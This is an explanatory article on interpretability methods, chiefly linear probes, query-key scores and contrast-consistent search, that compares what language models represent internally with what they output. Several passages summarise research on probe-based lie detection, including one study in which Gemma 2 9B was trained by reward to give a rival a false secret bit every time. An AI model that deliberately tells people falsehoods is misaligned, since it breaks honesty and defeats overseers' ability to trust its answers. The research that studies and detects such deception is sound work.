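# Linear probes and query-key scores as ways to find what a language model represents but does not output

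## Hidden states, attention heads and the two ways of reading them

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. People mostly judge what a model represents by its answers, but the network also computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations, before it produces an answer. Several research groups have reported cases in which the answer is wrong but a fairly simple calculation on the activations yields the right one. One such calculation is the linear probe, a classifier that researchers train on the activations using labelled examples. Another is the query-key score, which compares two vectors that the model already computes inside a component called an attention head.

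### One question, from text to answer

Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, use a question about which singer appeared in the 1992 baseball film *A League of Their Own*. Option A is Brandy, B is Madonna (the correct answer), C is Garth Brooks and D is Whitney Houston. Options E and F let the model choose "I don't know" or "None of the above", and neither is ever correct in their datasets. Each option is on its own line, and the prompt ends with "Answer:".

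In multiple-choice prompting, the prompt contains the question and all the options, and the model has to produce a letter. In the older format, cloze prompting, the prompt doesn't list the options, and the experimenter compares the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each candidate answer. Letters make grading easier because the experimenter only has to compare a few probabilities. But they also add a source of error unrelated to the subject matter, since some models lean towards "A" whatever the question, and others towards "D".

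The model's software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Llama 3.1 8B, an openly released model from Meta and the example here, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to the settings listed in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). In Llama models, "A" with a space before it and "A" without one are separate tokens, and Tulchinskii and colleagues found that dropping the space from the worked examples in a prompt often lowered performance noticeably. In one tokenisation they print for the singer question, the line break after Brandy is token 33, the one after Madonna is token 38, and those after Garth Brooks and Whitney Houston are tokens 46 and 53. Each of these line breaks ends an option, and both methods can be used there to look for information about that option.

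The model then replaces each token with a learned vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, and passes the vectors through 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the vector they received instead of replacing it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this architecture, the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The vector for one token after one layer is a *hidden state*, so a prompt of 70 tokens gives 70 × 32 = 2,240 hidden states.

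The hidden state at a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. The hidden state at the line break after Madonna can carry information about the question and options A and B, but not about Garth Brooks or Whitney Houston, whose names come later. The colon at the end of the prompt comes after all the options, so its hidden state can carry information about every one of them.

After the last layer the model uses the hidden state of that colon to compute one number for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The *output answer* is the option whose letter gets the highest probability:

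$$\hat d=\arg\max_{d_i} P(d_i \mid q,d,o)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o$ stands for the texts of the options, $d$ for their letters, and $d_i$ for one of those letters. If "D" is even slightly more probable than "B" and every other option letter, the output answer is Whitney Houston. This is true even if a token that is not an option letter is more probable than "D".

### What an attention head computes

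The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 32 heads per layer for the 8B model, or 1,024 in all. Each head applies three learned matrices to a token's hidden state $x$ (after a step that normalises its scale) and so obtains three much shorter vectors: a *query* $q=W_q x$, a *key* $k=W_k x$ and a *value* $v=W_v x$. In Llama 3.1 8B each of these has 128 numbers. The head compares the query of one token with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and the outcome determines how much of each token's value it passes on:

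$$a_{m,n}=\frac{\exp\left(q_m^\top k_n/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{j\le m}\exp\left(q_m^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)},\qquad o_m=\sum_{n\le m}a_{m,n}\,v_n$$

The index $m$ marks the position of the token that receives information, and $n$ the position of a token that may supply it. The dot product $q_m^\top k_n$ multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. For vectors of fixed magnitude, it is larger the closer their directions are. The number of components in each query and key is $d_k$, here 128. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of vectors with many components tend to be large. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$, and very large values would push softmax into a region where training makes little progress. Softmax takes the exponential of each scaled dot product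 and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights $a_{m,n}$, the *attention scores*, are positive and add up to one. The output $o_m$ is the average of the values, weighted by these scores. The model combines the outputs of all heads in the layer and adds the result to the hidden state of token $m$.

In the singer question, let $m$ be the final colon. Suppose that its query gives scaled dot products of 1, 4, 1 and 2 with the keys at the line breaks after options A to D, and that all other tokens score low enough to ignore. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.04, 0.81, 0.04 and 0.11. The head's output is then mostly the value vector from the line break after Madonna, so the head has in effect copied information about option B to the position just before the answer. Tulchinskii and colleagues use the term *select-and-copy head* for a head that does this based on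 what the options mean.

The newer Llama models have fewer keys than queries. In each layer, the 8B model computes 32 queries per token but only 8 keys and 8 values, so four heads share each key. Two heads whose scores differ on who the singer is may therefore have the same keys and differ only in their queries.

### What rotary position embedding changes

Apart from the rule that tokens draw only on earlier ones, nothing in the formula depends on word order. A model needs some further device to register that one token stands near another, and *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) names *rotary position embedding* (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed, as the most common one for the standard forms of attention. The method splits the 128 numbers of a query into 64 pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an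 angle proportional to the token's position. It does the same with the key. If $R_m$ denotes the rotation for position $m$, the dot product becomes

$$(R_m q_m)^\top (R_n k_n)=q_m^\top R_{n-m}\,k_n$$

so that only the distance between the two tokens counts and not where in the text they stand. As *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) points out, the rotation leaves the length of each vector unchanged. It can still change which key matches best. Take a single pair of numbers, with the query (1, 0) at token 72, the key (1, 0) at Madonna's line break and the key (0.9, 0) at Whitney Houston's. Without rotation Madonna scores 1 and Houston 0.9. Now let the pair turn by 0.02 radians per token. Madonna's line break is 34 tokens away and Houston's only 19, and the scores become about 0.78 and 0.84. Houston has overtaken Madonna purely because her name is nearer to the end of the prompt.

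A real head adds up 64 such pairs, which turn at very different speeds. The fastest turns by one radian per token, so it makes about eleven full turns in a 70-token prompt. The slowest in Llama 3 turns by roughly 1/500,000 of a radian per token and hardly moves over the same prompt. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) argues that this makes the slow pairs the most useful for matching tokens by meaning, but that such matching cannot remain robust over very long texts.

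Tulchinskii and colleagues leave the rotation out of the query-key score because they want heads that respond to what an option means and not to its place in the list. The score is the match that the head would compute if the colon and the line break were at the same position, which they never are. The option with the highest query-key score may not be the one with the highest attention score. The model doesn't use the query-key score itself when it answers, though it does use the vectors from which the score is computed.

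### Reading an answer from the singer question

To apply a linear probe to the singer question, a researcher first collects many other questions whose answers she knows. For each candidate answer she records a hidden state $h$, for instance the one at the line break after the option, and labels it true or false. Leaving the model's own weights unchanged, she then fits a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w^\top h+b$ is high for true answers and low for false ones. She computes this number for Brandy, Madonna, Garth Brooks and Whitney Houston, and the probe's answer is the singer with the highest number. She also has to choose where in the network to take $h$. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes eight places within every layer, or 256 in a model with 32 layers, and reports that the usual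 choice, the output of the final layer, is often not the best.

With the query-key score the researcher fits no weights. She picks one head, by checking on a small set of labelled questions which head most often gives the right option. For the singer question she takes that head's query at the final colon, position $N$, and its keys at the line breaks $t_1, t_2, \dots$ that close the options, and computes

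$$S(d_i)=q_N^\top k_{t_i}$$

for each. The option with the largest dot product is the answer. Her labelled examples have served only to choose among 1,024 heads, whereas a probe on a full hidden state uses them to set 4,097 numbers. On the other hand, the probe can pick up any property that a straight line through the activations separates, and the query-key score is confined to comparisons that some head already has the matrices to make.

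### Where the comparison comes from

In a paper first published in October 2024, Tulchinskii and colleagues discuss earlier studies that found that information in a model's earlier layers gets lost or altered before the output. They write that these studies "mainly focus on linear probes of hidden representations", and that their own results show that disagreement between the model's output and its internal representations also appears in query-key interactions and attention maps.

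This claim makes attention heads a second place to look, but the paper's experiments cannot settle whether they show more than the hidden states or only the same cases, because the paper includes no linear probe as a baseline. It compares the query-key score with the output answer, the attention score, cloze prompting, and PriDe, a method that corrects for a model's preference for particular letters. How a probe would have done has to be inferred from the two formulas and from separate studies, which often used other models and other questions.

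The paper nevertheless makes the strong claim that where the score beats the output, parts in the middle of the model "already know the right answers". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives a reason for caution about such claims. If someone threw block letters into a pond, they suggest, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Similarly, a successful probe indicates that information is likely present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. Millière and Buckner are also sceptical of conclusions based on attention patterns alone. The pond comparison fits the query-key score less well, because a head's queries and keys are part of the model itself. But the researcher still chose the head because it gave right answers, and removed the rotation that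 the model applies.

Suppose a probe picks out Madonna, the query at the colon matches Madonna's key best, and the model answers "D". What can we conclude from each of the two readings about what the model represents?

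## What counts as a gap between output and internal representation

In the singer question, the probe and the query-key score both disagree with the output answer, and a *gap* is a disagreement of this kind. Let $a_1,\dots,a_k$ be the candidate answers and $r(a_i)$ the number that a reading gives to each of them, which is $w^\top h+b$ for a linear probe and $q_N^\top k_{t_i}$ for the query-key score. A question shows a gap if

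$$\arg\max_{a_i} r(a_i)\neq\arg\max_{a_i}P(a_i\mid\text{prompt})$$

The definition doesn't depend on the correct answer, so if the model answers "D" and the probe picks Brandy, that is a gap even though both are wrong.

Two accuracies don't reveal how many gaps there are, because their difference depends only on the balance between the cases that favour the reading and those that favour the output:

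$$\text{acc}_{\text{reading}}-\text{acc}_{\text{output}}=P(\text{only the reading is right})-P(\text{only the output is right})$$

In *Structured but Silent* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B had to classify 920 queries by the capabilities they require. Only the probes had all three labels right for 29.6% of the queries, and only the model's written answer did for 3.6%. The probes therefore lead by 26 percentage points and account for about 89% of the queries that only one method got right. Shares of 50% and 24% would give the same lead, but would make it much harder to argue that the probes simply recovered information that the model represented but did not output.

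Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define what they call hidden knowledge more strictly. For each question, they collect correct and incorrect answers and define $K$ as the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some score computed from its internal activations has a higher average $K$ than every score computed from its output probabilities, by a statistically reliable margin. In practice, they compare a linear probe with three output scores.

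One test question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. These generation probabilities ranked the right answer above the wrong one in 3 of 8 pairs. A second measure, P(True), is the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. It ranked 5 pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all 8. Yet the probe's highest score, for "Volvo Buses", was only 0.465. If the probe had been used to classify single answers as true or false with the usual cut-off of 0.5, it would have rejected every candidate, including the right ones. This is a reason to define the gap by comparing candidates for the same question.

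### Formatting, letters, thresholds and deliberate falsehood

A model may give an unusable reply even when its probabilities favour the right option. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models to answer YES or NO to whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its list of premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, was right in 84.8% of its free replies, but 113 replies contained neither YES nor NO. When the researchers instead took the more probable of the two words as the model's answer, accuracy rose to 94.3%. The definition of a gap also uses the more probable word, so those 113 replies count as gaps only if a reading disagrees with that word.

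An admission of uncertainty is harder to classify. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that the correct answer is often among the top-ranked tokens when a model outputs "unsure". The definition doesn't cover that output if "unsure" isn't one of the options. In the singer question, however, "I don't know" is option E. A model that answers "E" while the probe picks Madonna therefore shows a gap, even though the model has made no false claim about who was in the film.

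A model that prefers the letter "D" may answer "D" whichever singer is listed beside it, which produces gaps unrelated to the singers. Shuffling the options exposes this, because the model then names a different singer but keeps the same letter. Villuri and colleagues found a case that looks similar but has a different cause. They told Qwen3 4B to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not. With one order of the options, the model's preference for "B" was almost always stronger for invalid conclusions than for valid ones. The model therefore separated the two groups well but attached the wrong letter to each. A general preference for "B" would instead have raised the scores of both groups equally, without changing their ranking. The definition counts these reversed cases as gaps, and no correction for letter preference removes them.

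Poor calibration is the most common source of confusion in the same experiments. Qwen3 0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions, so it was right exactly half the time. A linear probe, tested on logical structures absent from its training data, was right on 89.8%. It must have rejected at least 477 of the 600 invalid conclusions, and each of those is a gap. But Villuri and colleagues also examined the margin, which is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO just before softmax. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. The margin was always above zero, but it was usually higher for valid conclusions. Moving the cut-off from 0 to about 2.9 raised accuracy to 81.0%, which closed 31 of the roughly 40 points between the output and the probe without using the hidden states in earlier layers.

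The remaining gap can be measured by comparing AUCs. AUC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one, and 0.5 is chance. The margin had an AUC of 0.887 and the probe 0.964, and in the 8B model the difference shrank to 0.008. Villuri and colleagues call a verdict miscalibrated if the margin ranks the cases well but the cut-off is in the wrong place, and concealed if only a probe ranks them well. If neither does, they treat the verdict as absent. They found this in the 0.6B model when it had to track an ant through four to six moves on a grid, with AUCs of 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe. The model that always answers YES has hundreds of gaps under the definition, but only a small part of its verdict is hidden from someone who can see its output probabilities.

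A model can also give a false answer because its training rewarded it for that. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained Gemma 2 9B in a game where the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model earns a reward for telling an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The trained model gave the rival the wrong bit every time. A probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals separated the two values of the true bit perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, so with a suitable cut-off every answer to a rival would count as a gap. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on the same activations. It ranked the cases almost exactly backwards, matching the false answers, so it would show hardly any gap.

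The definition doesn't include intent, so a rewarded falsehood counts the same as an ordinary error. Jayabahu's result also shows that the number of gaps depends on how a researcher fits the probe, even when the model and its answers stay the same. Because the prompt states the bit, the successful probe may only be reading a copy of the input.

### The 2023 study of GPT2-XL and GPT-J

Several researchers had compared disagreements between probes and outputs to lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined whether this comparison fits, using two early open models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In the paper's opening example, a model gives a high probability to "yes" when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while a probe on the model's hidden states favours "no".

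They used three datasets and turned each into a choice between two answers. BoolQ contains yes–no questions drawn from search queries. SciQ contains science exam questions, for which they kept the right answer and one wrong one. CREAK consists of true and false factual assertions. The output answer was the option with the higher probability. The probe was a logistic regression on the last hidden state of the final layer, trained on the labelled training examples of each dataset. They also combined the two, and obtained these accuracies in percent:

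| Dataset | GPT2-XL output | GPT2-XL probe | GPT2-XL combined | GPT-J output | GPT-J probe | GPT-J combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe was more accurate than the output in all six comparisons, but the size of its lead varied widely. For GPT-J on BoolQ, the lead was 0.7 percentage points. Given those two accuracies, the probe and the output could disagree on anywhere from 0.7% to 75.7% of the questions.

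Liu and colleagues therefore sorted the disagreements by confidence. In *confabulation*, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. For example, the model might give "yes" a probability of 95% on the question about Sting while the probe gives "no" 55%. In *"deception"*, the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The Sting question would fall here if the probe gave "no" 95%. They keep the word "deception" for consistency with earlier papers and make no claim about intentions. *Heterogeneity* means that the probe does better on some groups of questions and the output on others, so a single question can't establish it.

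Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. On BoolQ and SciQ, cases where only the output was right were nearly as common as cases where only the probe was right, and confident contradictions were rare. Only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases, along with many errors by the probe. It is also the dataset on which both models' outputs were about as accurate as chance. A misplaced cut-off, like that of the always-YES model, would produce this accuracy and could also produce confident errors. The published accuracies aren't enough to tell whether this happened, but Liu and colleagues used only one prompt template per experiment and thought better prompts would likely change the pattern substantially, especially on CREAK.

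They attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration. A method is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right. GPT-J's probes were close to well calibrated, while its outputs were reasonably calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on the other two datasets. However, correcting calibration changes accuracy only where it moves an answer's probability across 50%. If the outputs exaggerate every probability equally in both directions, correcting them doesn't change which option is picked.

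The combined method averages the two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{combined}}(a\mid q)=\lambda\,p_{\text{probe}}(a\mid q)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{output}}(a\mid q)$$

Liu and colleagues chose the weight $\lambda$ on 500 further examples from each dataset. The average beat the probe in four of the six cases, most clearly for GPT-J on SciQ, where accuracy rose from 88.6% to 90.5%. The output must therefore carry useful information that the probe misses. They describe the SciQ gains as nearly as large as the probe's gain over the output, but this overstates the result for GPT-J, where the average gained 1.9 points over the probe and the probe gained 4.5 points over the output.

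The comparison also favours the probe because it had learned from labelled examples, while the model had answered without any. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT2-XL (continued its training) on correct question–answer pairs. The fine-tuned model's output then beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. Fine-tuning may have taught the model new facts or made it easier for the model to express ones it already had, and the accuracies fit both explanations.

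### What later models add

The relevant later studies measure the disagreement in other ways and don't repeat the three-class count. Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on four kinds of fact, and the probe beat all three output scores in all twelve combinations of model and fact type. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best output score (14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma). A single misplaced cut-off can't explain this, because $K$ compares answers to the same question, and adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change their ranking.

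A bias towards particular answers could explain part of the gap. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested for this bias in eight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They averaged the final hidden state over many questions, and in 67% to 82% of the failures this average favoured the wrong token over the right one. The bias was stronger towards tokens that are frequent in ordinary text. But when they removed the component associated with frequency, the right token came first in only 1.7% to 5.4% of the failures. The Qwen3 models, released in 2025, showed a similar pattern.

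The measured gap also depends on the questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2 7B on SciQ and two other standard datasets. P(True) had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as the 0.91 to 0.97 from a reading of the hidden states. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, probes on four models reached 0.80 to 0.94, while the output measures reached only 0.44 to 0.64. GPT-J's 4.5-point gap on SciQ may therefore be a poor guide to the gap in a stronger model whose output a researcher reads with P(True).

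### From a gap to a claim about knowledge

The step from such results to "the model knows but does not say" needs four premises:

1. On the questions that the output gets wrong, the reading is right more often than a reader without hidden knowledge would be.
2. This success comes from the model and not from the labels used to build the reader.
3. What the reader picks up is correctness and not something that merely tends to accompany it.
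4. The information is available to the process that produces the output.

The comparison in the first premise is necessary because some readers correct errors by luck. On questions the output got wrong, a random choice is right half the time with two options and a quarter of the time with four. With four options, a reader that detects only that the output is wrong, and then guesses among the other three, is right a third of the time. In the logic task of Villuri and colleagues, Qwen3 4B made 82 errors. The probe was right on 52 of them (63.4%), while random guessing would average 41.

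For open questions the chance level is less obvious, so Ruscio and Thompson trained a control probe with randomly assigned labels. The real probe ranked the first token of the correct answer above those of similar answers in 27% to 31% of the failures, against 10% to 15% for the control. If the control had done as well, the premise would be false. However, the three kinds of reader they tried often picked out different questions, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of the failures. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that a model represents the correct answers to some questions it gets wrong than the claim that it represents Madonna in this particular question.

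To test whether the labels explain a probe's performance, a researcher can give the same labels to a method that has no access to the model. In the logic task, the probe reached an AUC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for a measure of word overlap and 0.642 for a separate text encoder. But when Villuri and colleagues had the models write conclusions themselves, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness as well as the hidden states or better. Such a result refutes the premise that there is a gap between output and internal representation for that task.

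In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used a different control, predicting one model's errors from another model's hidden states. On ordinary test sets this mostly worked about as well as using the model's own states, partly because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions. Where the models differed, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. High probe accuracy is therefore not evidence of something peculiar to the model under study. But the fact that another model's states work doesn't by itself refute the premise, since two models may have learned the same fact.

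Correctness often coincides with other properties. True statements are often also the more likely text, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) adds two more properties, what a role-played persona believes and whether a reply complies with instructions. For each of the three, the paper builds a dataset in which the property and the truth conflict. If the reading follows the property instead of the truth there, the third premise is false. Jayabahu's conversations with allies cannot provide this test, because the true bit and the answer the task prescribes are identical in all of them.

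A probe meant to detect correct answers may also be picking up how difficult the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) controls for this by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so that recognising hard questions can't help. Villuri and colleagues tested the effect of plausibility by removing the premises from the prompt. The probe scored 0.962 with the premises and still reached 0.817 without them, so much of its success came from how plausible the conclusions sounded. When the invalid conclusions only swapped the roles of the same words, it scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, which is much better evidence that the reading depends on the logic. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that a truth probe should also abstain on statements that are neither true nor false. A probe that confidently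 labels them is probably responding to something other than truth.

Even a reading that passes all these tests may find information that has no effect on the answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model had chosen the wrong candidate, 37 times the chance rate. The paper offers this as evidence that the information is "present but not used". *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) finds that one probe can detect whether a mathematical problem is solvable and another can predict what the model will say about it. It treats a low similarity between the two probes' directions as a sign that the model represents the two separately. Neither result shows that the output process has access to what the probes found. To test that, researchers have to alter the information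 that a reading picks up, including on questions that the model answers correctly. If the output never changes, the fourth premise is false.

This premise is easiest to defend when the information is barely hidden. In the always-YES model, the verdict clearly reaches the output stage because it appears in the margin, but anyone with access to the output probabilities can recover most of it. Information in a middle layer is better hidden, but it is harder to show that it influences the answer.

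## Linear probes on hidden states: method, controls and findings

Before fitting a probe, researchers choose which statements to collect and where in the network to read the hidden states. Choices like these largely determine whether the probe's success comes from the model and whether the probe has picked up correctness.

### Building a probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied Meta's Llama 2 models with short factual statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada." To decide where to read the hidden states, they ended a prompt with this statement, followed by "This statement is:". They ran the prompt again with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true. They then copied one hidden state at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and recorded how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Copying had a strong effect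 at the name of the city, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They placed their probes on the full stop of the statement, whose hidden state can carry information about the whole statement, and used layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The word before the full stop was less suitable because its hidden states sometimes grouped by the word itself, so statements ending in "China" lay close together whether they were true or false.

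The researcher then runs every statement through the model and stores the hidden state $h_i$ with a label $y_i$, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The standard way to fit the probe is logistic regression. It turns the score $w^\top h+b$ into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma$,

$$p(h)=\sigma(w^\top h+b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)}}$$

and finds the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

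$$L(w,b)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\log p(h_i)+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-p(h_i)\big)\Big]$$

A true statement adds 0.11 to the sum if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most.

Finally, she tests the probe on statements she kept out of the training set. She also needs separate data for choosing the layer, because if she tries all 32 layers and reports the best test result, that result is partly luck. Gekhman and colleagues chose the layer using a separate set of about 200 questions. Villuri and colleagues repeated the choice within the training data for every test, which changed their AUC by no more than 0.001.

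Gekhman and colleagues describe two ways in which the source of the labelled answers can mislead a probe. If a researcher invents the wrong answers, the model will often assign them a low probability, and the probe may learn to recognise improbable text. If the researcher labels the model's own answers instead, most of the right ones will come from questions whose answers the model has learned, and most of the wrong ones from questions whose answers it hasn't. The probe may then learn to distinguish these two kinds of question.

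Gekhman and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by training only on questions that the model answered correctly. They used the model's answer as the true example. To get a false example, they sampled more answers, using a setting that makes improbable words more frequent, until the model produced a wrong one. They didn't check whether the other two designs fail in these ways. Their own design doesn't fully remove likelihood either, because the true example is always the answer the model prefers.

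### The difference of class means

A simpler method needs no optimisation. The researcher averages the hidden states of the true statements ($\mu^+$) and of the false ones ($\mu^-$) and uses the difference as the probe's direction:

$$\theta=\mu^+-\mu^-,\qquad p(h)=\sigma(\theta^\top h)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state after subtracting the average over the whole dataset, so the formula needs no constant $b$.

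Marks and Tegmark recommend this method because logistic regression can find a direction that classifies well but isn't the direction along which truth changes the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. Truth contributes (1, 0) and falsehood (−1, 0). A second property, such as how well known the city is, contributes $f$ times (0.6, 0.8), where $f$ ranges from −3 to 3 for true and false statements alike. The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference, (2, 0), points along the truth direction. But a true statement with $f=-2$ has the hidden state (−0.2, −1.6). Its score, the dot product with that difference, is −0.4, so the probe classifies it as false. Logistic regression moves towards the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the second property. Along that direction, every true statement scores 0.8 and every false one −0.8.

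When Marks and Tegmark test on the same kind of data as they trained on, they correct the difference of means for this interference:

$$p(h)=\sigma(\theta^\top\Sigma^{-1}h)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the hidden states vary within each class. In the example, correcting for this variation turns (1, 0) into almost exactly the logistic direction. For new topics, the paper uses the uncorrected direction, which transferred about as well as logistic regression in the larger Llama 2 models but worse in the smallest, with 7 billion parameters. Adding the uncorrected direction to the hidden states also affected the model's answers more than adding the logistic direction did.

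### Contrast-consistent search

Both methods require someone who knows which statements are true. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), uses no truth labels in training. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question.

For each question, the researcher writes a contrast pair, such as "Was Madonna in *A League of Their Own*? Yes" ($x^+$) and the same question followed by "No" ($x^-$). She records a hidden state for each version, then normalizes the "Yes" and "No" states separately by subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, the probe could simply detect the final word, which *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes as the most salient difference between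 the two versions.

She then fits a probe of the same sigmoid form, but with a different loss. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, give it as

$$L_{\text{CCS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(p(x_i^+)-(1-p(x_i^-))\big)^2+\min\{p(x_i^+),p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big]$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also make it zero, and *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains that the second term is meant to discourage this. The loss is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1. If the probe gives 0.9 to both "Yes" and "No", the loss is 1.45. After training, the score for "Yes" is the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$.

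The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". If the two probabilities in each pair add up to one, replacing every $p$ with $1-p$ leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues describe a way to identify the "true" end without labels, using conjunctions of statements. Researchers still need labels to measure the probe's accuracy.

### Random labels and transfer to new topics

A linear probe on a full hidden state has so many parameters that its accuracy on the training examples means little. Gekhman and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions with one right and one wrong answer each, which gives 4,000 hidden states. For Llama 3 8B, the probe has 4,097 parameters, so it can almost always separate 4,000 points perfectly, whatever their labels.

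Villuri and colleagues, citing Hewitt and Liang (2019), say that probes need controls to separate what the hidden states represent from what the probe itself can learn. Ruscio and Thompson's random labels are one such control, because they show how well a probe can do by memorising. For example, if "Volvo" is randomly labelled "true" and appears in both the training and test questions, the probe can score well by memorising the name, without any information about who builds which bus.

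Gekhman and colleagues removed the test questions from the training data to limit memorisation. For questions about spouses, they also made sure that nobody asked about in a training question was an answer in the test set, and that nobody asked about in a test question was an answer in the training set. Training on 2,000 questions instead of 1,000 made little difference, which suggests that the probe wasn't learning facts one by one.

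In a harder test, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on one topic and tested them on another. The training statements compared numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and included matching "smaller than" statements. The test statements were about Spanish vocabulary, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained with logistic regression, the difference of means and CCS all exceeded 95% accuracy. Labels on number comparisons contain no information about Spanish words, so that information must have come from the model. The probes may still have responded to how probable the text was rather than whether it was true, because the true version of these Spanish statements is nearly always more probable.

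### Negation and the most prominent feature

According to Marks and Tegmark, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) noted that Azaria and Mitchell's truth classifiers failed on statements containing "not". CCS probes have similar difficulties. We would expect this if a probe had learned a property that coincides with truth in plain statements but not in negated ones.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that one such property is close association. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so a probe that detects association will accept both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China". Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $a$ be 1 for a strong association and −1 for a weak one. In plain statements $a=t$, and in negated ones $a=-t$. The average of $a$ among true statements minus its average among false ones is therefore 2 in the plain set, −2 in the negated set and 0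 in an equal mixture. The same difference for $t$ is 2 in all three, so a probe trained on the mixture can use truth, but not association, to separate true statements from false ones.

Adding negated statements about cities to the plain ones in training improved transfer, mainly to negated statements about Spanish words. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones also helped, even though most of the test statements had a quite different form. The choice of layer matters too. In the early layers of the 13B model, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is roughly opposite to the one for their negations. In the middle layers the two directions are at right angles, and later they align. A probe trained on plain statements at too early a layer will therefore do badly on negated ones, even if a later layer has a direction common to both.

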